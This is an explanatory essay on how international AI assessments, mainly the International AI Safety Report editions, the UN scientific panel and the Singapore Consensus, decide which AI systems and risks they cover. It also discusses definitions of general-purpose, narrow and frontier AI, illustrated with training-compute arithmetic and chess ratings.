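# Which AI systems a report on general-purpose AI covers, and where the frontier begins

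## What do "general-purpose", "narrow" and "frontier" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for software that does work people once thought needed a human mind, from filtering spam to drafting contracts. General-purpose AI models can perform a wide variety of tasks, or developers can adapt them to do so. Narrow AI specialises in one task or a few very similar ones. Frontier AI consists of the general-purpose models at or near the highest performance of their time.

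These terms matter most to people who write or act on assessments of AI. No assessment can cover all AI. A spam filter can fail by losing a job offer or letting a fraudster's message through, but studying those failures gives little help to someone who wants to know whether a chatbot can write malware. Any assessment, such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, is therefore limited to a chosen set of systems, and its findings hold for that set. An official who reads that AI can now find flaws in software, and then worries about the program that scores loan applications, is applying the finding to a system it doesn't cover.

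### Models, systems and fine-tuning

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input to compute an output. Training sets the parameters. The model produces an output for an example, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of examples.

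A system is what people use, and it consists of one or more models plus parts such as an interface, filters or tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. One model can also be part of many systems, as when a company builds its customer-service chatbot on a model that another company trained.

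It is easy to confuse a model with a system built on it, and doing so causes mistakes. A system may include a filter that blocks dangerous requests, so users cannot get everything the model could supply. It may also include tools that let it do much more than the model alone. For example, a chatbot that can run programs could in principle run a chess engine and play at the engine's strength, however little chess the model knows. Testing only the model misses both effects, but results from testing one system are a poor guide to the next system built on the same model.

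Fine-tuning adapts an existing model by training it further on a smaller dataset. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general-purpose model on radiology images. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, whereas some researchers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. This difference is a good reason to count adaptation in the definition of general-purpose AI, because with modest work, someone other than the developer may give a model abilities it lacked at release.

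A modality is a type of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images, audio, video or robot actions. A multimodal model works with more than one. The number of modalities a model handles does not determine how many tasks it can do. A text-only model can do hundreds of tasks, while a camera system that reads number plates handles both images and text but does only one.

### Training compute

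Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. In other settings, "compute" can mean the chips themselves or their speed in operations per second.

For most current language models a rough formula gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

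A token is a chunk of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. To process the token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. With 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, about 67 times as many.

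The formula is only rough. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts. The formula also leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of the text. It fits the first stage of training best, but recent gains have come increasingly from later stages, which need a separate estimate, and from extra computation when the model is used, which is not training compute.

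Even an exact figure would measure only the work that went into a model, which doesn't determine how many kinds of task the model can do. Stockfish is the strongest chess program in the world, and its developers have used hundreds of billions of positions to train it, but it plays only chess.

### Breadth and level of performance

Generality is the range of distinct tasks a model can do, and level of performance is how well it does them. The two are separate, as four examples show, but people discussing "advanced AI" often treat them as one scale, from simple specialised programs to clever general ones.

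| | Broad range of tasks | One task |
|---|---|---|
| High level of performance | GPT-6 Astra, a leading chatbot model | Stockfish, a superhuman chess program |
| Modest level of performance | Gemma 4 31B, a small open language model | A simple spam filter |

GPT-6 Astra was among the leading models of autumn 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, covers new results on the gaps between prime numbers, advances in health and the sciences, long programming projects, the use of professional software and the discovery of unknown security holes. The model is both broad and highly capable, and only systems that are both count as frontier AI.

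Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters that anyone can download, also summarises, translates, answers questions and writes code, though it does most of these things less well. It is still a general-purpose model, because the definition depends on the variety of tasks a model can do, not how well it does them. The frontier also moves over time. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and no longer is, though it can still do as wide a range of tasks as it could then.

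A spam filter is a narrow system with modest abilities. A simple one records how often each word appeared in past junk and in past legitimate mail, adds up the evidence from the words in a new message, and blocks the message if the total passes a cutoff. It is useful and cheap to run, but a careful person would probably sort the same mail better. It is narrow because it can only produce a spam score, even when the input is a chess position.

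Stockfish is just as narrow. It searches through possible sequences of moves, scores the resulting positions with a small neural network, and picks the move that leads to the best outcome against good replies. On the fastest hardware it searches more than 500 million positions a second, and its developers say it is stronger than any human even on old or low-end machines. The newest release, from September 2026, prints an error message and shuts down if it is given an invalid chess position.

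General-purpose language models are still weaker than specialised chess engines, though they have improved a lot since August 2025. That month, when Google launched a public contest for language models at board and card games, its *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* conceded that specialised engines "would beat every frontier model without a doubt". A hobby leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating, estimated from real results using Glicko-2*, estimates the rating each model would have on the chess site Lichess. In November 2026 the best language model, a version of Google's Gemini 4, was rated 2243, GPT-6 Astra 1996 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 1867. (On such scales, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to take about 91% of the points.) Only a conventional engine called eubos ranked above them all, with 63 wins and a draw in 64 games, and it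 is far weaker than Stockfish.

These ratings are uncertain, since Gemini's rests on 13 games and Claude's on 11. Subtracting them from the 3652 that *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives for Stockfish in April 2026 would not give a reliable gap, because that figure comes from a list that rates engines against other engines. The order is not in doubt, though. Gemma 4 31B was rated 159, below a program that picks moves at random, whose rating the leaderboard fixes at 400. Gemma's two lost games are thin evidence, but illegal moves probably explain much of its low rating. About 9% of its first attempts at a move were illegal, and at that rate it would get through a forty-move game without an illegal first attempt about one time in forty.

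Queen, the subject of *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), falls between narrow and general-purpose AI. Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton built it by joining a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero to a small off-the-shelf language model. The chess network processes the board position, and the language model turns the network's output into a move and an explanation in English. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026), the chess network alone has an Elo rating of 2987, Queen has 2697, and the language model without the network has 514, having lost all 32 of its games. Queen can explain its moves but is somewhat weaker than the chess network alone. Nearly all its strength comes from that narrow part, though someone who saw only the fluent English might well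 credit the language model.

A general-purpose model's level differs from task to task. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) set leading models from five companies against each other at chess, poker and the bluffing game Werewolf, without tools or fine-tuning. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, about 15 big blinds (the standard forced bet) per hundred hands. GPT-5.2 was the best poker player, winning about 47 big blinds per hundred hands, but came only fourth at chess. Claude Opus 4.5 came near the bottom at chess but made a solid profit at poker.

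Old models can also outrank newer ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from September 2023, scores 1643 on the chessbenchllm leaderboard, ahead of most of the newer models listed, though no one would call it a frontier model in 2026. It names a move directly, without written reasoning, and does this well for reasons that are unclear. Calling a model "frontier" is therefore a judgement about many tasks at once, and people who weigh the tasks differently can disagree about models near the boundary.

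### Artificial general intelligence is a different idea

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a much higher standard than general-purpose AI. Definitions of AGI vary, but most describe a system that matches or exceeds people across nearly the whole range of intellectual work. A model counts as general-purpose AI if it can do a wide variety of tasks, even if it does many of them badly, so Gemma 4 31B easily qualifies. There is no fixed number of tasks, although lawmakers have had to choose a test.

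Leading models easily clear that lower bar but still have odd gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this pattern "jagged", meaning that a system does well at some difficult tasks and fails at simpler ones. GPT-6 Astra, for example, contributed to research on prime numbers, but it won 22 of its 61 games on the chess leaderboard and lost 28. Its estimated rating is about 1760 on the international federation's scale, the level of a decent club player. Whether such a model is close to AGI depends on how one defines AGI, but someone who expects AGI next year and someone who expects it never to arrive can still agree that the model is general-purpose.

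### Systems, risks and uses

Writers can limit an assessment to certain AI systems. They can also limit it to certain risks, such as cyberattacks or job losses, or to certain uses of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis.

Suppose a hospital uses a narrow program to look for tumours in X-rays, and its doctors also ask a general-purpose chatbot questions. An assessment of AI in diagnosis covers both systems. An assessment of general-purpose AI covers only the chatbot, but includes all its other uses, from homework to hacking. An assessment of AI and cyberattacks would cover either system only if someone could use it to break into the hospital's network, or could break into the system itself.

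People most often confuse a narrow use with a narrow system. A dental practice that runs its booking page on a leading model is using the model for a narrow task, but the model keeps all its other capabilities. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that training establishes a model's capabilities, every system built on the model inherits them, and no single application shows them all. Someone inspecting the booking page, for example, would not learn that the model behind it can find security holes.

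There is still a case for starting from uses. Harm happens in a particular setting, and the same model can be harmless in a dentist's office but dangerous in a court. Most rule-makers seem to favor this approach. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, none of them home to a frontier developer, prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. The drawback, in their view, is that enforcement has to wait for harm.

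An assessment can also combine these limits. One that covers only general-purpose systems, and only risks of large-scale disaster, excludes a biased credit-scoring program both because the program is narrow and because it harms applicants one at a time. Readers can't infer from this omission whether credit scoring is safe.

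## Which systems and risks do the international reports cover?

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international AI Safety Summit. They agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. They also issued a short joint statement. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is the official text of that statement and defines frontier AI.

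The definition covers highly capable general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". Both must match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. A general-purpose model that meets this standard counts as frontier AI whether or not anyone expects it to cause harm, while a narrow program counts only if it could also cause harm. The governments gave no examples of such programs, but they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, so they may have had in mind software that only finds security holes or designs biological molecules.

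The governments presumably meant to compare a narrow program with the most advanced models on the program's own task. Stockfish, for example, beats all of them at chess but can't do anything else. If the comparison were across all tasks, no narrow program would pass, and the clause would cover nothing. Many narrow programs easily pass on their own task, so in practice whether one is covered depends on its potential for harm.

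The UK government's own definition mentions only general-purpose models, as quoted in coverage of the summit by Out-Law News, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. The governments may have added the clause on narrow AI while negotiating their joint text.

The declaration also covers much more than the frontier. Its signatories listed fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and human rights among the issues that urgently need attention, and called all of them "critically important". That passage matters for a later dispute because the safety report cites the declaration as a reason to concentrate on the frontier.

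### Three editions of the safety report

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired all three editions. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026.

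All three reports cover general-purpose AI, and none includes the Bletchley Declaration's clause on harmful narrow AI. The 2026 edition quotes the declaration's sentence about risks at the frontier but stops before the part that mentions narrow systems. Its glossary describes frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI".

The editions differ slightly on models adapted for narrower tasks. In the interim report, a system counts as general-purpose if it runs on a general-purpose model or on a specialised model derived from one. In the 2025 edition, a general-purpose model adapted to do mainly a narrower set of tasks is itself still general-purpose, and so is any system built on it. Adapting includes fine-tuning the model, prompting it in specific ways, and connecting it to other software.

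This rule classifies a program by the model it was built from, regardless of what the program now does. Suppose two hospitals buy software that flags tumours in X-rays. One vendor trained its model from scratch on X-rays, and the other fine-tuned a general-purpose model. The two products may perform identically, but the report covers only the fine-tuned one. It also seems to cover Queen, the Princeton chess program, which, unlike Stockfish, contains an off-the-shelf language model.

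The argument for the rule is that an adapted model usually keeps its other capabilities. That argument is weaker when the new model keeps little of the original. In distillation, for example, a small "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If a company uses a leading chatbot to teach a tiny model to sort support tickets, the tiny model is in a sense derived from general-purpose AI, but it can only sort tickets. The interim wording ("derived from") arguably covers it, while the 2025 wording ("adapted") arguably doesn't.

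Bengio, Clare and colleagues give no such rule in their scope statement. They note that people often adapt general-purpose models and systems to particular domains, which suggests that adapted versions still count.

### Why narrow AI and autonomous weapons were left out

The two earlier editions explicitly exclude narrow AI. The interim report gives three reasons: time was short, progress had been fastest in general-purpose AI, and the risks of general-purpose AI were less studied and understood. The 2025 edition gives only the last two. It still excludes narrow AI despite eight more months of preparation, so lack of time was probably never the main reason.

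Both editions list biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations among the harms narrow AI can cause. They left it out on the grounds that others already understood these problems better, so a new international review would add less.

The same passage gives lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, as an example of narrow AI in military use. The writers explain that "such topics are covered in other fora", but it isn't clear whether they mean only the military topics or also the hiring, driving and medical cases just before.

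Other forums cover weapons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, records that talks on autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York in 2025, and that the UN secretary-general published a first report on AI in the military domain. SIPRI also found that many of the conversations about AI, peace and security were still exploratory. These are mostly talks between states rather than scientific reviews of the evidence, so they don't provide a military counterpart to the safety report.

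The exclusion also has a gap because it classifies autonomous weapons as narrow AI and doesn't address weapons that run on a general-purpose model.

The scope statement and introduction of the 2026 edition do not explicitly exclude narrow AI or autonomous weapons. This makes little difference for narrow AI, because the scope statement names only general-purpose AI and the glossary defines narrow AI as its opposite. It may make more difference for military uses, because a general-purpose model that an army used to choose targets would fall within the scope as written. However, none of the edition's sections on risks is about warfare. The closest are the sections on cyberattacks, which discuss attackers associated with states, and on biological and chemical weapons.

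### A capability limit that few models could meet

The two earlier editions also limit their scope by capability, focusing on general-purpose AI systems "at least as capable as today's most advanced general-purpose AI".

Read literally, this covers almost no models. If capability were a single number, only the top model and any tied with it would qualify. When capability is measured across many separate tasks, there might be no qualifying model. In Google's Game Arena contest, for instance, no model led at every game.

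The examples in the 2025 edition show that "most advanced" means most advanced of its kind, rather than most advanced overall. The edition names GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and AlphaFold 3. The first two are chatbot models, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules and can't hold a conversation, so nobody could rank it against GPT-4o on one scale.

The report stopped taking in evidence on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in January, OpenAI announced early results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note saying that o3 did significantly better than any previous model on a number of the field's hardest tests. If an announced but unreleased model counts, the chatbot models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were already outside the report's own limit on the day it was published. Elsewhere, the same edition still lists GPT-4, then 21 months old, among the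 most powerful language models.

It makes more sense to read "most advanced" as a loose group of leading models and "at least" as allowing for future ones. The summary at the front of the 2025 edition supports this reading, since it describes the focus as the most advanced systems at the time of writing, plus future systems that might be more capable.

A strict limit would also have excluded most open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Both full editions have a section on these models, which usually trail the leaders. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda discussed below, puts the best of them 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). They present a distinct problem because developers can't recall them and users can easily remove their safeguards.

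Bengio, Clare and colleagues replaced the "at least as capable" wording in their statement of scope with a focus on "the most capable general-purpose AI systems". Their table of examples is much broader, with 38 systems ranging from language models to robot controllers. It includes GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leaders of the time, but also Apertus, an open Swiss language model that was not. Hunyuan-Large, AlphaFold 3 and two systems from 2023, DALL-E 3 and PaLM-E, appear in the lists of both full editions, thirteen months apart.

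This is not necessarily a contradiction, because the table illustrates types of general-purpose AI, and a system can belong to a type without being the best of that type. But a reader would be wrong to take the table as a list of the systems whose risks the report assesses.

### Using evidence about systems that are out of scope

The interim report and the 2025 edition exclude narrow AI as a subject, but both say that they use evidence about its risks throughout.

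That is reasonable for some risks. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it, depends mostly on the user. A doctor who stops double-checking a tumour detector may well do the same with a chatbot, so research on the detector is useful evidence about the chatbot.

The inference is much weaker for other risks. A narrow hiring program trained on one company's past decisions can learn that company's prejudices, while a general-purpose model picks up biases from a huge amount of text and from later training, so its biases may differ in size and even in direction. Finding that the hiring program disfavours women doesn't establish that a general-purpose model does, or by how much. A study of spam filters would provide almost no evidence about loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control.

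Using evidence from narrow systems also weakens the case for excluding them. If findings about narrow systems carry over to general ones for a given risk, that risk doesn't depend much on generality. The exclusion is probably due to workload, since a review that also covered every hiring, driving and medical program would be many times as long.

### From thirteen risks to eight

The 2025 report left the scope of later reports undecided. In the 2026 report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues distinguish the systems they cover (the "scope") from the risks they concentrate on (the "focus"). The scope is still general-purpose AI, but the focus is now "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

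The report doesn't fully separate "focus" from "scope". A footnote says the new focus makes the report's scope narrower than in 2025, when it also covered "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The two editions' tables of contents show the full change.

| Type of risk | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
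| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

The number of sections on risks fell from thirteen to eight, with six removed and one added, on human autonomy. The removed sections covered the global research divide, market concentration and the four topics in the footnote. All six topics also had sections in the interim report, so they had been part of the project from the start.

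The 2026 report still mentions some topics that no longer have their own section. For example, it notes that models do worse in languages that are rare in their training data. But it no longer reviews the evidence on bias, the gaps in that evidence, or the choices it leaves to policymakers.

The writers give several reasons for the change, which they made after consulting widely. They think careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high. They describe an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may choose measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. They think this dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration's emphasis on the frontier, and they want to complement broader assessments, especially that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts.

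The appeal to the Bletchley Declaration is fair but incomplete. The governments that signed it singled out frontier AI and asked for more research on it, but they also called bias and privacy critically important. The 2026 report partly acknowledges this by noting that the declaration recognised these broader concerns.

Uncertainty doesn't explain the choice of topics very well either. The writers kept harms from AI-generated media even though they say the evidence for those harms is now robust. They dropped the environment, although the evidence there is poor. The UN panel lists it among the areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, because nobody measures energy, water, emissions and waste in a standard way across the life of an AI system. The environment also isn't obviously separate from the frontier, since training the largest models takes enormous amounts of electricity.

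The remaining reason, division of labour, is the most convincing, because two reports that cover the same topics waste experts' time. But it holds only if someone else covers the topics that were dropped.

### Does harm follow generality or novelty?

The main objection to narrowing the scope is that documented harm doesn't depend much on how general or new a system is. People also lose jobs, money and sometimes their lives because of ordinary software.

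According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), machine translation into Tigrinya, a language that 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has mistranslated smallpox as syphilis and gonorrhoea as diabetes. It has also told patients that the intravenous antibiotics they had received were insecticides. The danger to the patient is the same whether the error comes from a dedicated translation program, which is narrow, or a chatbot, which is general-purpose. This kind of failure is old, and better performance in English does little to fix it.

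The panel describes a less clear-cut case, a Romanian presidential election that the country's Constitutional Court annulled. Test accounts on a social media platform reportedly saw content for one candidate several times as often as content for a rival. The platform disputes the findings, and its role is one of several contested factors. But the software at issue was a recommendation algorithm, which is narrow AI by the safety report's definition. That definition gives the ranking of search results as an example.

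Some harms grow after the technology behind them is no longer at the frontier. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report a large increase in "nudification", the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent. They attribute it to video deepfake tools that became widely accessible through open models, and to commercial providers without effective safeguards. Few people could misuse convincing fake video when only a few companies could make it, and the harm spread once the technology was cheap and easy to get. The safety report covers such images, but a focus on the frontier is a poor guide to when they do the most damage.

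There are good replies to this objection. Documented harm has already happened, so a review that relied only on it would always favour familiar problems and would not cover an engineered pandemic until one had occurred. The evidence dilemma is real, and it is worst for dangers that have not yet caused harm.

CFG, a Brussels think tank, made a related argument in defence of the Bletchley summit. It said that governments could reasonably give frontier AI its own summit because of its unusual qualities, and that this didn't mean they should neglect older systems. But one of its examples of frontier AI behaving unexpectedly was a self-driving car that endangers other road users, and other groups treat such cars as a standard case of narrow AI. Even people who want to focus on the frontier can find it hard to keep older systems out of the argument.

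Much of the disagreement is about what an assessment is for. If it is meant to tell governments where AI is hurting people, leaving out bias and privacy is a serious omission. The narrower scope makes sense if the aim is to reduce uncertainty about what may come next, but the topics should then match the areas of greatest uncertainty more closely than they do. In either case, someone who reads only the 2026 edition may assume that the eight risks it covers are the only important ones.

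### The UN panel covers all kinds of AI, but not the military

The UN panel has a much wider remit. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August 2025, requires the panel to report annually on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, whereas the safety report concentrates on risks. The resolution sets no condition on how general or capable the AI must be.

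The only firm limit is the exclusion of military uses. In the preamble, the General Assembly notes that the panel's activities "are limited to the non-military domain". The numbered paragraphs that set out the panel's tasks don't repeat this limit, but the panel treats it as binding. In section 4.2 of the preliminary report, its members explain that they therefore don't address military applications or lethal autonomous weapons. They also leave out the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies, to the extent that it concerns the military domain.

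This last exclusion depends on who is acting and why, so the same technology can fall on either side of it. Suppose a model can help its users make a nerve agent. The panel can consider the case if a terrorist group uses the model, but not if an army's weapons programme uses it for the same purpose. The panel lists chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors among the main gaps in the evidence. Anyone who tests the model for this capability beforehand can't know which of the two will use it.

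A separate UN General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, does not cover civilian AI. The two resolutions divide AI into civilian and military domains, but a general-purpose model can belong to both at once. The military resolution also does not create a scientific panel like the civilian one.

The panel's first report also covers less than the panel's mandate. The members say they focus mainly on general-purpose AI because companies are now deploying it at scale. They discuss narrow AI, which they call task-specific, mostly to point out that it brings measurable benefits when the task is well defined and the data exist. They don't claim to be complete and say they concentrate on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks.

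The panel has largely picked up the topics that the safety report dropped, but it did so late. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the month the safety report came out. According to the United Nations, they first met on 3 March, after the safety report had already handed several topics over to the panel. At that meeting they elected Bengio and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The preliminary report followed on 1 July, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027.

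The environment is now part of one of the panel's seven domains, and the panel plans a separate brief on it. Discrimination and the uneven quality of AI across languages get substantial coverage. Privacy comes up in connection with human rights and AI companions, which collect intimate information about their users. Coverage of copyright is weakest, since it appears neither in the titles of the seven domains nor among the briefs announced so far, though the list of briefs is open-ended.

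Bengio now leads both projects, and other people have worked on both. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, for example, were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report and sit on the UN panel. The two bodies cover different ground mainly because they have different mandates, not because their scientists disagree.

### The Singapore Consensus limits the kind of research

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a research agenda that came out of a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of leading AI companies and government safety institutes. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe it as a complement to the safety report and use that report's definition of general-purpose AI. They include models that work with images, video, audio or robotic actions, and exclude narrow systems such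 as self-driving cars.

They also have a new limit, which is that they cover only technical research on making AI more trustworthy, not research on policy. This restricts the kind of solution they consider but leaves the choice of risks fairly open. The agenda includes cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, as well as child safety, mental health and consumer protection.

The Singapore agenda's reasoning about child safety differs from that of the 2026 safety report. It describes the science of preventing AI-generated abuse images as comparatively mature, but still lacking common standards, wider adoption, and safeguards that people can't easily strip out. The problem would rank low if uncertainty alone determined priority, because experts already know a lot about what to do, but the agenda includes it because the harm continues.

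Four cases show how differently the current documents work. The entries follow from the documents' stated limits and do not show how much space each topic gets.

| Case | 2026 safety report | UN panel | 2026 Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A CV-screening program, trained from scratch, rejects women unfairly | Outside: narrow AI | Inside | Outside: narrow AI |
| A chatbot gives biased advice about job applicants | System inside, but bias is outside the focus | Inside | Inside, as a technical problem |
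| Criminals use a chatbot to write malware | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| An army uses a general-purpose model to choose targets | System inside, but no section on warfare | Outside: military | Not excluded |

The malware case is the only one that all three clearly cover. The unfair CV program and the biased chatbot may harm the same applicant in the same way, but only the UN panel covers both without reservation. The UN panel is also the only one of the three that expressly excludes the army's model.

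## Can counting or measuring tasks separate general from narrow systems?

The international safety reports define general-purpose AI by the variety of tasks it can do, but they don't say how many tasks make a wide variety or how to count them. Nobody needs an exact test to classify GPT-6 Astra or a spam filter. The lack of one is a problem for classifying the systems in between, and for writing laws, which must either apply to a company or not.

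The European Union faced this problem in 2022 and 2023 while negotiating its AI Act. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, drafted a definition of general-purpose systems so loose that it might have covered linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. In one survey, 45% of European start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under the draft, and another 13% weren't sure. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, describe this confusion and compare four ways to resolve it, based on quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence. Their paper predates the final law and most of today's measuring tools, so it is now mainly useful as an overview of the options.

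### Four tests from 2023

Quantity is the most direct approach: count the tasks. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a think tank, had suggested a stopgap rule in 2022. A system would be general-purpose if one could reasonably foresee it doing a broad range of tasks, say ten or more, from an official EU list without substantial modification. (He would have preferred a minimum score on a standard European test of generality, but neither the test nor the list existed.)

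Counting the tasks a system can do is the right kind of test, because it measures variety and mostly ignores skill. Gemma 4 31B passes and Stockfish fails, however well each plays chess. But someone has to decide what counts as being able to do a task. Uuk and colleagues give the example of a rudimentary autocomplete program, which could in theory write the rest of a complex report but would do it badly. A list of tasks also goes out of date as people invent new ones, and if the threshold is ten tasks, a developer can avoid the rules by stopping at nine.

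The performance approach deals with the autocomplete program by measuring how well a system does each task. Evaluators would use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and set a pass mark. But how broad a system is then depends partly on the pass mark. A model that does 200 tasks at a beginner's level and five at a professional's is general-purpose under a low mark and narrow under a high one. If the mark is high enough, only frontier models count as general-purpose. Developers also have a reason to let a model do badly on purpose.

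Adaptability means how easily a system takes on a task it wasn't built for. A face-recognition program is useless without a picture of a face, whereas a language model can often do a new task after reading a description of it ("zero-shot" learning) or a few examples ("few-shot"). Measuring adaptability works well for detecting general models inside narrow products. AI Dungeon, for instance, was a fantasy role-playing game that ran on the language model GPT-3, and players found prompts that let them use the rest of GPT-3's abilities.

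But the effort needed to adapt a system varies continuously. With enough data and money, engineers can retrain many narrow networks for another job, so an adaptability test needs a limit, such as a few examples, a thousand examples, or a month of work. Uuk and colleagues also point out that some systems without a fixed purpose don't learn in this way, so failing the test wouldn't prove that a system is narrow.

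The last approach is to look for emergence, meaning abilities that appear only when a model is made larger. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters may do things that the same design can't do with 1 billion. By late 2022 researchers had listed more than 100 such abilities in language models. Emergence seemed relevant because a developer can't credibly promise that a system has one fixed purpose if new abilities appear without anyone planning them.

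Emergent abilities are still the weakest of the four tests. Evaluators can't reliably identify them in advance, most of the evidence comes from language models, and Uuk and colleagues concede that a system without emergent abilities may still be general-purpose. The way evaluators score a test can also make steady improvement look like a sudden new ability. Suppose an answer has ten steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. If the steps are independent, the success rate is p¹⁰, which is 0.1% when p is 0.5, 35% when p is 0.9 and 90% when p is 0.99.

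Uuk and colleagues recommend treating a system as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any one of the four approaches, but they add that the approaches work best together. These recommendations conflict. Under an "any one" rule, a system only has to pass the loosest test, so a badly designed count would let in narrow systems that the other three tests would exclude.

### When are two tasks distinct?

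All four approaches depend on a way to decide whether something is one task or two. A performance test needs a list of tasks to score, and "learning a new task" is unclear until someone defines what counts as new.

Uuk and colleagues considered several existing lists of tasks. O*NET, a US database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements, each associated with an occupation. It also groups work into about 300 broader "intermediate work activities", such as analysing data or coaching. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks, including identifying the legal moves in a chess position.

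The two O*NET lists describe the same work, but one has about 65 times as many entries. Ten tasks make up 0.05% of the long list and about 3% of the short one. The long list treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks, so a chatbot that can draft a memo to a finance minister may be credited with both. BIG-bench's tasks are for language models, so an image generator would probably score nothing, however varied its pictures.

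Whether a system counts as general-purpose can depend on how its tasks are counted. Suppose a program only translates between English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. If translation is a task, the program does one. If each pair of languages is a task, it does 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10. But translating French into English is a different job from translating English into French, and if each direction is a task, the program does 5 × 4 = 20. Under a ten-task threshold, it is narrow on the first count and general-purpose on the other two. It only just qualifies when pairs are counted, and its developer could make it narrow by dropping Italian, which would leave six pairs.

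The count can also go the other way. A chatbot does only one task if the task is "reply to messages".

The translator is surely narrow, because its twenty directions are all very similar tasks. But that verdict depends on how similar the tasks are and not on the number ten, so the rule needs a measure of similarity.

One way to count tasks is to treat two as the same if whoever can do one can nearly always do the other. This works badly because the count depends on which people or systems evaluators test. Every human grandmaster can hold a conversation, but the chess program Stockfish can't. And if evaluators tested only language models, translation and programming might look like a single task, because stronger models tend to be better at most things.

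*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes in a footnote that the size of a "task" and the meaning of a "wide range" depend on each other. A rule can use broad domains or specific problem types and get the same result, as long as it adjusts the required range to match. Requiring three broad domains might have the same effect as requiring 200 small tasks. A threshold of ten therefore can't be interpreted without the list of tasks it counts.

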